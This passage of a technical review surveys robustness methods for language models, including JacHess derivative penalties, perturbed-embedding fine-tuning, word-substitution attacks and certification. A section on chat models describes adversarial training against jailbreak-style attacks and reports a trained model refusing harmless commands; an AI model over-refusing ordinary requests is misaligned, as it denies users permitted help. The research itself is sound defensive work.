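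With 20% of tokens replaced, plain Llama-2-7B's score fell from .868 to .786, and the smoothed version's fell from .895 to .829. The next table gives the drop for each method, in points.

| Points lost at 20% corruption | BERT | OPT-125M | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 8.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Jacobian, unlabelled texts | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
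| Cross-Hölder, unlabelled texts | 7.8 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| JacHess, training texts | 6.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| JacHess, unlabelled texts | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

JacHess helped the small models, cutting the loss by a third in BERT and by more than half in OPT-125M. The preprint also has results for OPT-1.3B, where the loss fell from 8.3 points to 4.4.

The two largest models look different. OPT-6.7B lost 5.7 points under corruption with or without JacHess, so JacHess's whole lead on corrupted text was already there on clean text. With an ordinary penalty on the weights, the model lost slightly less. Llama lost 1.6 points less with JacHess than with plain fine-tuning, but it lost less still with the simple Jacobian penalty, which had lowered clean accuracy. Jukić and Šnajder give no spread across seeds for the corrupted scores, so differences of half a point may be noise. It is also unclear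 whether size explains the difference, because they trained only the two largest models with LoRA.

The row for JacHess on training texts is the best evidence that smoothing itself accounts for some of the gain in robustness. With no additional text, this version lost less than plain fine-tuning in all four models, though by less than a point in OPT-6.7B.

Replacing words with an unknown token is also an imperfect stand-in for real errors. Some of the drop in performance is unavoidable, since no model can recover the verdict from "The film was" followed by a blank. The replacement resembles neither a typo nor a paraphrase, and the unknown token hardly ever appears in Llama 2's training data because the tokeniser spells out unfamiliar characters as bytes.

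### Calibration

JacHess also improved calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On the six GLUE tasks with two labels, it fell from .034 to .017 for Llama and from .037 to .024 for OPT-6.7B.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better.

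| Brier score | BERT | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | .213 | .256 | .184 | .189 | .167 |
| Cross-Hölder, unlabelled texts | .202 | .233 | .193 | .157 | .163 |
| JacHess, unlabelled texts | .184 | .204 | .157 | .094 | .089 |

The Brier scores for the two largest models roughly halved. The Brier score improves when a model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely, and also when the model separates right answers from wrong ones more decisively. Most of the smoothed models' improvement probably came from better separation, because plain Llama's confidence was already within about three points of its accuracy on average.

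Good calibration counts in favour of JacHess because extreme overconfidence can make a model look robust when it isn't. But Jukić and Šnajder compared JacHess only with plain fine-tuning and Cross-Hölder. They did not test dividing a plain model's scores by a constant, a remedy for overconfidence that takes much less computation.

### Six changes of domain

Jukić and Šnajder tested distribution shift by pairing datasets for the same task in different domains. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset, using unlabelled texts from that dataset only, and tested it on the other. The pairs were SST-2 and IMDb (film reviews), RTE and QNLI (inference), and MRPC and QQP (whether two sentences or questions mean the same).

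| Trained on → tested on | OPT-6.7B, plain | OPT-6.7B, JacHess | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | .832 | .879 | .892 | .915 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | .789 | .804 | .824 | .838 |
| RTE → QNLI | .742 | .795 | .768 | .796 |
| QNLI → RTE | .794 | .815 | .832 | .852 |
| MRPC → QQP | .693 | .729 | .741 | .787 |
| QQP → MRPC | .764 | .810 | .790 | .861 |

The smoothed models scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Cross-Hölder scored even higher from SST-2 to IMDb, reaching .809 for OPT and .846 for Llama.

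As with the missing words, some of this lead existed before the shift. Plain Llama scored .957 on SST-2 and dropped 13.3 points on IMDb, while the smoothed version scored .973 and dropped 13.5. The drop can be calculated for every pair except the one that starts from IMDb, which isn't a GLUE task. For Llama, JacHess reduced the drop by more than a point in only one of those five transfers, from QQP to MRPC, where it went from 12.0 points to 6.8. For OPT-6.7B, the largest reduction was 2.7 points. JacHess still improves accuracy in the new domain, but little of that improvement comes from handling the shift better.

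Plain Llama scored higher on RTE after training on QNLI (.832) than after training on RTE itself (.781), most likely because RTE has a much smaller training set.

### Where smoothing helps and where it hurts

Jukić and Šnajder's ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, suggest that most of JacHess's gain comes from the Hessian penalty, which limits how fast the sensitivity changes, and little from the Jacobian penalty, which limits the sensitivity itself. With only the Jacobian penalised, still at every layer, JacHess scored between 0.5 points below plain fine-tuning (OPT-1.3B) and 1.2 points above it (BERT). Sampling ten Hessian dimensions per layer added another 1.9 to 4.1 points.

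Every model did worse with fifty dimensions than with ten. Llama fell from .895 to .880 and BERT from .783 to .754, although both remained above plain fine-tuning. Jukić and Šnajder attribute this to excessive smoothing. But their formula sums the Hessian norms instead of averaging them, so going from ten to fifty dimensions also makes the Hessian penalty about five times as heavy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the broader sample or the stronger penalty caused the drop.

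The choice of layers mattered more. Restricting JacHess to the scores gave .874 on Llama, compared with .883 for equal weights on all layers and .895 for the softmax weights. Reversing the weights, so that the roughest layers received the strongest penalty, was worse than no smoothing. It lowered performance by 2.3 points on OPT-1.3B, 3.3 on OPT-6.7B and 4.9 on Llama.

This result suggests that some layers need to be sensitive to work well, and that fine-tuning works best when it leaves those layers alone. If smoother were always better, the roughest layers should have had the most to gain. Jukić and Šnajder chose the best settings by their scores on the same development sets they used for the main comparison, which probably makes JacHess look slightly better than it is.

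Performance rose sharply as the number of unlabelled texts increased to 1,000 and only marginally after that, though adding more continued to reduce the variation between seeds. Training Llama took 3.2 times as long with equal numbers of unlabelled and labelled texts, and about 1.22 times as long with one unlabelled text for every ten labelled, the usual ratio in these experiments. Jukić ran everything on a single machine with four consumer graphics cards.

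### Nothing guaranteed between the points

The margin argument requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, but the Jacobian norm measured at a text is only a lower bound. Lowering the norm at the training texts may not lower L, because the norm can still be as large as before at other points.

A function of one variable makes the gap plain:

f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π).

The first and second derivatives of f are both zero at every whole number, so a penalty on them measured only at those points would also be zero. But f still rises by 1 from each whole number to the next, and its slope is 2 halfway between them. If the whole numbers were the embeddings of real words, f would look perfectly smooth at every word, yet replacing any word with a different one would change the output.

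Jukić and Šnajder acknowledge that the bound is a lower bound. They cite studies in which the estimated Lipschitz constants of neural networks stayed close to it, and infer that reducing the bound should reduce the constants. The two may not stay close when training reduces the Jacobian at particular points. The Hessian term helps somewhat, since a slope that changes slowly at x is less likely to be steep nearby. But the Hessian is also measured at a point, and changing a word often moves the input more than a short distance. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from a heuristic analysis of the first layer that only a small fraction of token substitutions stay within the radius that its robustness argument covers.

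Such penalties can work in practice despite the lack of a guarantee. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the gradient norm only at unaltered photographs. Their image classifiers achieved over 90% of the performance of adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This worked only in networks whose activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside each layer, were smooth. The common alternative, ReLU, is max(0, x). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient just past the jump. Among the JacHess models, the OPT family uses ReLU, while BERT and Llama use smooth functions. The corruption results don't split by activation function, since OPT-125M benefited most and OPT-6.7B least.

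The equivalent experiment is missing for language. Jukić and Šnajder did not test worst-case attacks on words or embeddings. In the summary of his thesis chapter, Jukić writes that JacHess makes models more resilient to adversarial inputs, but in the chapter he tests only random noise, unknown tokens and changes of domain. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes regularisation in general as usually requiring less computation than adversarial training but potentially weaker against targeted attacks.

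### Derivative penalties since JacHess

Work from 2025 and 2026 has taken the idea in other directions but has not repeated the JacHess experiments on newer language models. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), the most similar work on text, penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings. It replaces a chosen percentage of the tokens, or searches a list of misleading words for the replacements that raise the gradient most, then measures the gradient at the altered text. This partly answers the objection about gaps between points, because the gradient is measured at the embeddings of actual replacement words. However, because the method penalises the gradient of the loss rather than of the scores, a model can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident.

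*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) adds a related term that keeps the model away from badly conditioned regions of its representation space. On Wikipedia text, the regularised model deteriorated more slowly than the baseline as noise in the embeddings grew, and also when the noise pushed all the tokens along one shared direction. Both tests perturb embeddings, so they don't show what happens when someone changes a word.

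*RobustVLA* applies a Jacobian penalty to a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. *RobustVLA* (2025) penalises the squared gradient of the log probability of an action with respect to what the robot observes, but caps it at a maximum G so that extreme values don't dominate training:

min{ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G }.

As a side effect of the cap, the most sensitive cases, which an attacker would look for first, contribute nothing to the smoothing. The expression is constant above G, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero there.

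Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, penalise a derivative inside the attention layers. An attention head distributes its attention over the other positions as a set of probabilities. Yudin and colleagues prove that the Jacobian of the softmax that produces them has a spectral norm of at most

p₁·(1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. The value is 0.5 when a head divides its attention equally between two positions. It drops to 0.02 when 99% goes to one position and 1% to another, and to 0.001 when the head spreads its attention evenly over a thousand. Heads are therefore most sensitive when they hesitate between two candidates.

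Penalising this quantity reduced the Jacobian norm of whole image classifiers and improved their results under attack, but Yudin and colleagues did not test language models. They found that the training signal through a head vanishes at both extremes, so a strong penalty could make heads harder to train. They correctly define the local Lipschitz constant as the largest Jacobian norm in a ball around the input, but use the norm at the data points, which leaves the same gap as in JacHess. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review covering their method, still calls constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers an open research problem.

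It is also possible to penalise curvature without computing a single second derivative. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to protect models against quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory. Add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to the scores z, and expand the loss to second order. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other, which leaves

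E[Loss(z + ε)] ≈ Loss(z) + (σ²/2)·Tr(H),

where Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. For a softmax classifier, that sum is Σp(1−p), the factor that also makes confident predictions look flat.

The same expansion holds for noise added to the embeddings, with the Hessian taken with respect to them. Training on noisy embeddings therefore roughly penalises the Hessian. In this penalty, positive curvature in one direction can cancel negative curvature in another, but JacHess avoids this by penalising norms.

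## Training on perturbed embeddings

A derivative penalty like JacHess's measures a model's sensitivity at each training text. A simpler method changes the text's embeddings slightly, runs the model again and trains it to give the same answer. This requires no second derivatives, and it tests the effect of a finite change. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published several versions for fine-tuning BERT and related models, mostly to raise accuracy on ordinary text. Later versions with larger perturbations made some models much harder to fool with word substitutions, though it is unclear how much of that gain comes from a smoother map.

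### Four objectives

The method of Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, adds this penalty to the loss, averaged over the training texts:

max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x̃), f(x)).

Here f gives the label probabilities, and D is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With two labels it reduces to

D = (p − q)·(m − m′),

where p and m are the probability and margin of the chosen label on the original embeddings, and q and m′ are its values on the perturbed ones. If a perturbation lowers the film review's margin from 2 to 1.4, the probability falls from 88% to 80%, and D is about 0.05. If the margin falls by the same 0.6 from a starting value of 5, D is only 0.003. A model can therefore reduce this penalty by becoming more confident, which can also mask gradients from an attacker.

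Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, do not compare outputs. They train the model to give the correct label y at K perturbed points:

min over w of the average of (1/K)·Σₜ max over δₜ of Loss(x + δₜ, y).

The search for δₜ starts at a random point and takes K steps to increase the loss, staying within a distance ε of x. The usual form of adversarial training, projected gradient descent (PGD), updates the weights using only the final point. FreeLB uses all K points because the pass that finds the next perturbation can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation.

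R3F, from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, drops the search. It draws random noise z and minimises

Loss + λ·D(f(x), f(x + z)).

A variant called R4F also divides each weight matrix of the final classifier by its largest singular value, so that the classifier's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Aghajanyan and colleagues intend this to limit how far the representations move. Limiting the classifier's sensitivity can't do that by itself, because the classifier may ignore directions in which the representations move a long way.

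Layerwise noise stability regularisation, or LNSR, also uses random noise but compares representations rather than probabilities. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, add Gaussian noise z at one layer b and penalise its effect on every layer r from there on:

Σᵣ λᵣ·‖fᵣ(x_b + z) − fᵣ(x_b)‖².

If the noise has standard deviation σ and fᵣ is close to quadratic over that range, the average of each squared distance is

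σ²‖J‖_F² + (σ⁴/4)·Σ_d [2‖H_d‖_F² + (tr H_d)²],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Hua and colleagues leave out some of the Hessian terms, but their conclusion holds. No term can be negative, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel, as they can when a model simply trains on noisy inputs. With σ = 0.01, however, the factor on the Jacobian is 1/10,000 and the factor on the Hessian is 1/400,000,000. Small noise therefore penalises almost nothing but the Jacobian, whereas most of JacHess's gain seemed to come from the Hessian.

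| Method | Perturbation | What training penalises |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Worst case, by gradient search | Change in the label probabilities |
| FreeLB | Worst case, by gradient search | Loss on the correct label at K points |
| R3F and R4F | Random noise | Change in the label probabilities |
| LNSR | Random noise | Change in the representations of all later layers |

Random-noise methods take less computation than adversarial ones, but they test only the model's average sensitivity to perturbations. Aghajanyan and colleagues count 3 forward passes per update for ordinary fine-tuning, 4 for R3F, and 6 or more for SMART or FreeLB, treating a backward pass as two forward passes.

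### One SMART update

With the settings that Jiang and colleagues published, a single update goes as follows.

1. The algorithm takes a batch of texts, looks up their embeddings x, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every coordinate to get x̃. It needs this random start because D has its minimum at x̃ = x, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow.
2. It runs both x and x̃ through the model and computes the gradient of D with respect to x̃.
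3. It divides the gradient by its largest entry, multiplies the result by 0.001 and adds it to x̃.
4. It clips each coordinate of x̃ to within 0.00001 of x. The step was a hundred times this radius, so any coordinate whose gradient exceeds a few per cent of the largest ends up at or near the edge.
5. It adds up the ordinary loss, the smoothness penalty (with a weight of 1, 3 or 5) and a second penalty, and changes the model's weights to lower the total.
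6. It mixes the new weights into a running average of earlier ones.

The second penalty in step 5 compares the model's current output on the unaltered text with the output from the averaged weights. Jiang and colleagues call this proximal point optimisation. It stops fine-tuning from changing the predictions too abruptly, but it is not a smoothness penalty because it involves no perturbed embeddings.

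When the radius is this small, the smoothness penalty can be tiny. Suppose the film review has four tokens of 768 numbers each, as in standard BERT, and the margin's gradient has length 4. The margin can then change by at most 0.0022, which gives a D of about 0.0000005, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.13. Even a gradient 100 times as long would raise D only to 0.005.

### Gains on unaltered text

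SMART's best-known results are for BERT on two inference tasks. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. On MNLI, which has 393,000, it rose from 84.5% to 85.6%. Most of the results that Jiang and colleagues report, including these, are gains in clean accuracy. They also tested SMART with each penalty removed in turn.

| Clean accuracy | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
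|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SMART without the proximal penalty | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

On RTE, either penalty alone gave nearly the whole gain. This suggests that fine-tuning on so few examples needed some constraint, and that smoothness was only one way to provide it. MNLI is better evidence for smoothing, because the smoothness penalty alone gave 0.9 of the 1.1 points, while the proximal penalty alone gave 0.3. So the smoothness penalty can't have been as negligible in practice as it was in the film-review estimate.

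The RTE gain shrank when Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger BERT with 25 random seeds. SMART raised the average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.2%, and LNSR raised it to 73.3%. The RTE development set has about 276 examples, so SMART's improvement amounts to about six more correct answers. Training on noisy representations without comparing outputs gave 70.6%, so comparing outputs seems to matter more than adding noise. LNSR lowered accuracy on the training examples from 95.9% to 90.7% but raised it on new ones, as one would expect if the penalty reduced overfitting.

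Zhu and colleagues also aimed for clean accuracy rather than security. On the GLUE benchmark, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and of RoBERTa, a stronger relative, from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains surprised people who knew adversarial training from computer vision, where it had lowered clean accuracy by as much as 10 to 15 points.

R3F used random noise and did at least as well as SMART and FreeLB on many of the same tasks, so searching for the worst-case perturbation is probably not what raises clean accuracy. R3F also helped on tasks without class labels, such as summarisation. On a set of Reddit posts, it raised a standard score for overlap with human summaries from 24.2 to 30.3.

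Jiang and colleagues report one test under the heading of robustness, on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to defeat earlier models. With training data from four collections, their method raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. The improvement came mainly from the third of the three rounds of questions (44.4% to 50.3%), while accuracy on the first round fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. The questions aren't altered versions of easier ones, so the test provides little evidence about sensitivity to wording.

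### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues also used smoothing to limit what they call representational collapse. Pretraining gives a model representations that are useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning may discard whatever the current task doesn't need. Measuring how far the representations move would not detect this loss, because adding the same constant to every vector moves them all without removing any information.

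"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" measured collapse by testing how useful the representations remained for other tasks. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, the experiment froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. If fine-tuning had erased information those tasks need, no linear layer could recover it. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six tasks, and either R3F or R4F gave the best. R3F and R4F both also did better than SMART.

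This is good evidence that the penalty preserves general information, which may help a model in a new domain. But all the inputs were unaltered texts, so the test doesn't show that the model resists typos or attacks. A follow-up, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), counts SMART and FreeLB among the methods that implicitly address collapse. Its baselines include R3F but not SMART or FreeLB, because R3F had outperformed both.

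### The radius and the size of a word

SMART's radius limits the change in each coordinate to 0.00001. In the miniature BERT described earlier, even the two closest tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.030 in one coordinate, so a word swap is thousands of times larger than any change SMART would train on. The standard BERT has a different embedding table, but its closest tokens would have to be thousands of times closer together than the miniature's for a swap to fall within SMART's radius.

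Zhu and colleagues' adversary can move embeddings in directions that no text edit could, so they argue that it is strictly stronger than an adversary that edits text. But replacing a word can move an embedding much farther than the radius allows, so each adversary can make changes that the other can't. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to training inside a fixed radius, but doesn't measure the distances.

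### Larger perturbations against word attacks

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) made the most useful comparison of defences in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They trained BERT with about a dozen defences and ran the same attacks on each, with the same limits on queries, candidate words and similarity to the original text. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a short news item (AG News) and 10% in a long film review (IMDB). BERT-Attack, in the table below, uses a language model to suggest replacement words.

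| Accuracy after attack | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked texts | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit on distance and uses more search steps, 30 for news and 10 for reviews. It did not reduce clean accuracy, and it had the highest accuracy in three of these four columns. In the fourth, BERT-Attack on news items, it did slightly worse than FreeLB.

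FreeLB++ changes both the distance limit and the number of steps, but Li, Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the limit. As they raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8% with FreeLB, and from 21.8% to 43.6% and then 45.2% with PGD. The two methods were nearly equal at the largest limit, so the limit seems to matter more than FreeLB's use of intermediate points. Under BERT-Attack, a larger limit helped PGD but not FreeLB.

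These limits apply to the whole text. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 44 words of an average news item, moves each word by only 0.15, so even the larger region may contain few other words. Results with a limit of 1 were identical to results with no limit, so the perturbations never grew that long. A step of 0.01 almost certainly can't reach another word, but FreeLB with that limit still did about 11 points better than plain BERT, so training on small steps can evidently help against large ones.

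Moving embeddings farther does not always improve robustness, which peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD, then declined. A likely reason is that a model trained on points too far from the original text learns to give the original label to nonsense. Formento and colleagues illustrated this by letting the search run much farther on a news item about Tiger Woods and looking up the nearest tokens. "Already" had become "strong", and other words had become fragments unrelated to the story.

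Li, Xu and colleagues did not calibrate the models before attacking them, so gradient masking may account for part of the gains. Their own results show that this effect can be large. One defence, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results, had an accuracy under TextFooler of 31.8% when they averaged the scores and 78.6% when they counted votes. They attribute the difference to the votes often being nearly unanimous, which leaves the attack without a signal to follow.

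### Single steps and longer training

Searching for a perturbation in 30 steps takes a lot of computation. Yang, Liu and He (2024) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that one step gives nearly the same direction as several, with the two perturbations having the same sign in more than 90% of coordinates. The direction for a given text also changed little from one pass over the training data to the next. Their method therefore takes a single step of length 0.2, starting in the direction it found for that text on the previous pass. It makes 30 passes over the data in the time five-step PGD takes to make 10.

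Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 24.5% to 70.8% on film reviews and from 20.5% to 62.3% on news items, while clean accuracy barely changed. On a question-answering inference task, it rose from 5.3% to 48.3%. The method also helped against a gradient-based attack, but less evenly. On news items, accuracy under that attack rose from 0.4% with plain BERT to only 26.5%.

Robustness was highest at a step length of 0.2 and dropped clearly at the largest lengths tested, up to 1. This may be consistent with the FreeLB++ results, because the perturbations in the FreeLB++ distance experiment were also shorter than 1.

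However, Yang, Liu and He took most of their baselines, including plain fine-tuning, from an earlier paper. The robustness of their own method rose steeply with the number of training passes, so longer training could explain some of its advantage. Longer training can also make a model more confident, which makes TextFooler's search harder. Fine-tuning BERT for 30 passes without perturbations, and calibrating it before the attack, would have tested both explanations.

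### Aligning clean and attacked texts

SemRoDe avoids the question of radius by training on real word substitutions. Formento and colleagues attack a tenth of the training texts in advance. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty on the distance between two groups of representations near the output, one from clean texts (h) and one from attacked texts (a). Their preferred measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

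MMD² = avg k(h, h′) + avg k(a, a′) − 2·avg k(h, a).

The function k is near 1 for two vectors that are close together and near 0 for two that are far apart. If the two groups are distributed the same way, all three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty doesn't require any particular text to stay close to its attacked version, so it shapes the arrangement of the representations more than it smooths the map. It also doesn't use labels, so in principle it could place attacked positive reviews among clean negative ones, which the ordinary loss has to prevent.

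On short film reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 13.8% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 85.8%. For RoBERTa, accuracy under attack rose from 12.0% to 54.8%. Adding the attacked texts to BERT's training data without the penalty gave 11.8%, so the improvement seems to come from the alignment. Training against one attack also protected against others. BERT models trained on substitutions from three other attacks scored between 38% and 40% under TextFooler, although all four attacks search for replacement words in a similar way.

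FreeLB++ reached only 16.4% in the same test, a far smaller gain than in the 2021 comparison. Differences between the texts may explain some of this, but FreeLB++ is not a reliable defence in every setting. It also took about 13 times as long to train as plain BERT, compared with about 3.4 times for SemRoDe, including the time to generate the attacks.

The choice of distance greatly affected robustness. When Formento and colleagues replaced the MMD with an L2 distance, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 8.0%, below that of ordinary BERT, and accuracy also fell under the other three attacks. Bringing clean and attacked representations closer is therefore not enough to make a model robust. It is unclear why the two distances gave different results, because training can lower either penalty by shrinking all the representations.

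Formento and colleagues expect their models to remain vulnerable to perturbed embeddings that do not correspond to any word, because training never includes such embeddings. If they are right, a model can become much more robust to word substitutions without becoming smooth in the space between word embeddings.

### Label smoothing as a control

Label smoothing changes only the target that the model learns to predict, and its name does not refer to smoothness in the embedding space. With K labels and a smoothing factor α, the correct label's target falls from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, and every other label's target rises from 0 to α/K. With α = 0.45 and two labels, the model learns to give the correct one a probability of 77.5%.

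*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022) compares BERT fine-tuned with and without label smoothing. It reports attack success rates, which the table below converts into accuracy after attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items (AG News) | 94.8 → 94.7 | 11 → 21 | 45 → 66 |
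| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 97.7 → 97.7 | 1 → 7 | 6 → 62 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.0 → 92.1 | 3 → 10 | 12 → 42 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 84.4 → 83.7 | 6 → 7 | 14 → 20 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 89.6 → 89.2 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 7 |

Under TextFooler, the gains range from 10 points on news items to almost nothing on SNLI and MR. Overconfidence can't explain these gains, because label smoothing makes a model less confident, which should give the attack a clearer signal. The gains under SemAttack, which uses the model's gradients, are much larger but less convincing. A defence that stops a gradient attack far better than a simple search may only be making the gradients less useful.

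The baselines for fast adversarial training include a related control, Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling to zero without perturbing anything. On film reviews, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 40.5%, compared with 26.3% for PGD.

A gain in robustness after training on perturbed embeddings therefore need not come from a smoother space. Any method that limits how closely a model fits its training labels might produce some of the same gain. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since FreeLB++ gained 32 points on news items and label smoothing gained 10, though in different studies with different attack settings. Label smoothing may also make the map smoother as a side effect. Testing this would require measuring the sensitivity of both kinds of model on a scale that ignores the size of the scores.

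### Continuous training of chat models

For chat models, the aim is usually that the model should keep refusing harmful requests however a user words them. Training on attacked text is slow because each example requires a long search over tokens. Xhonneux and Günnemann therefore perturbed the embeddings instead. Their main objective has three parts:

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good reply | u).

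Here x is a harmful request, δ is a small perturbation that makes the harmful reply more likely, and u is an ordinary request. The first two terms train the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The third term keeps the model useful, because without it the model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. A second version replaces the ordinary requests with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

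The objective rewards one particular response to inputs in the neighbourhood of harmful requests, rather than a smooth map in general. A model could meet it by refusing more readily.

Computing one perturbation took 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward passes for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on attacked text. Xhonneux and Günnemann calculated that their whole training took 299 times less computation than R2D2's. They tested models with two to seven billion weights against three kinds of text attack not used in training. Average robustness improved in every model, although one attack still often succeeded against two of them. That attack succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained with their method and 40% of the time against the same model trained with R2D2. With the second training objective, one small model resisted every attack in the main comparison,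 which used only 40 harmful requests.

They also included a control that many of the BERT studies lack. Fine-tuning with the same objective but without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were necessary.

The trained models lost a little accuracy on standard knowledge tests, and larger perturbations made them more robust but less useful. The knowledge tests can miss a more obvious problem because they often leave out the formatting that surrounds a user's message in a real chat. With that formatting, the R2D2 model refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story" but accepted the same request as a polite question. The training data consisted largely of harmful commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Xhonneux and Günnemann noticed some of this in their own models too, but those models refused far fewer of 40 harmless commands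 than R2D2 did.

Evidence that robustness in the embedding space predicts robustness to text attacks is limited. Xhonneux and Günnemann report a correlation of 0.99 between the two, with a p-value of 0.0075, but these figures imply a sample of only four models. They left larger models and new kinds of attack to later work. The 2026 continual-learning experiments on Llama 3.2 don't settle the question either, because they included only one attack on words.

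## Hard limits on sensitivity and certified robustness

Training on perturbed embeddings gives no guarantee against perturbations that the search didn't find. A certificate provides a guarantee, because it is a computed proof that no change within a stated distance can alter a model's answer to a particular text. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, since a model may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. Researchers have tried to certify text models by building networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and by taking a vote among a model's answers to many altered copies of the text.

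### Multiplying the layers

If one layer can magnify a change by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together can magnify it by at most 6. These limits are called Lipschitz constants, and multiplying them across all layers gives an upper bound on the whole network's constant. The constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, and common activation functions such as ReLU have a constant of 1.

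The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually higher than the constant of the whole network, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

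Residual connections make the bound grow with depth. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, so each step computes x + h(x). If h has a Lipschitz constant of L, the step has a constant of at most 1 + L, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes. If every h has a constant of 1, the bound for each step is 2. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 such steps, one for each attention block and one for each feed-forward block, so their combined bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. By the margin argument, a film review with a margin of 2 would then have a guaranteed safe distance of less than one ten-millionth.

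Leaving out the residual connections doesn't solve the problem. In work that Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, review, transformers without them lost sensitivity so fast with depth that their representations collapsed into very few directions. A weighted average works better:

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·h(x),

where N is the number of residual connections. If every h has a constant of 1, so does the whole stack, however deep it is. If every h has a constant of 2, the bound after 24 steps is (25/24)²⁴, or about 2.7, compared with 3²⁴ (about 280 billion) for ordinary addition.

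### Why attention has no global bound

All this assumes that each block has a finite constant, but standard dot-product attention has none. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this with a simple case in which each token is a single number. The output at token i is a weighted average of all N tokens, with weights proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ). If xᵢ = 0, all the products are 0, so the head attends equally to every token and outputs their mean. The derivative of that output with respect to xᵢ is

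a·Var(x) + 1/N,

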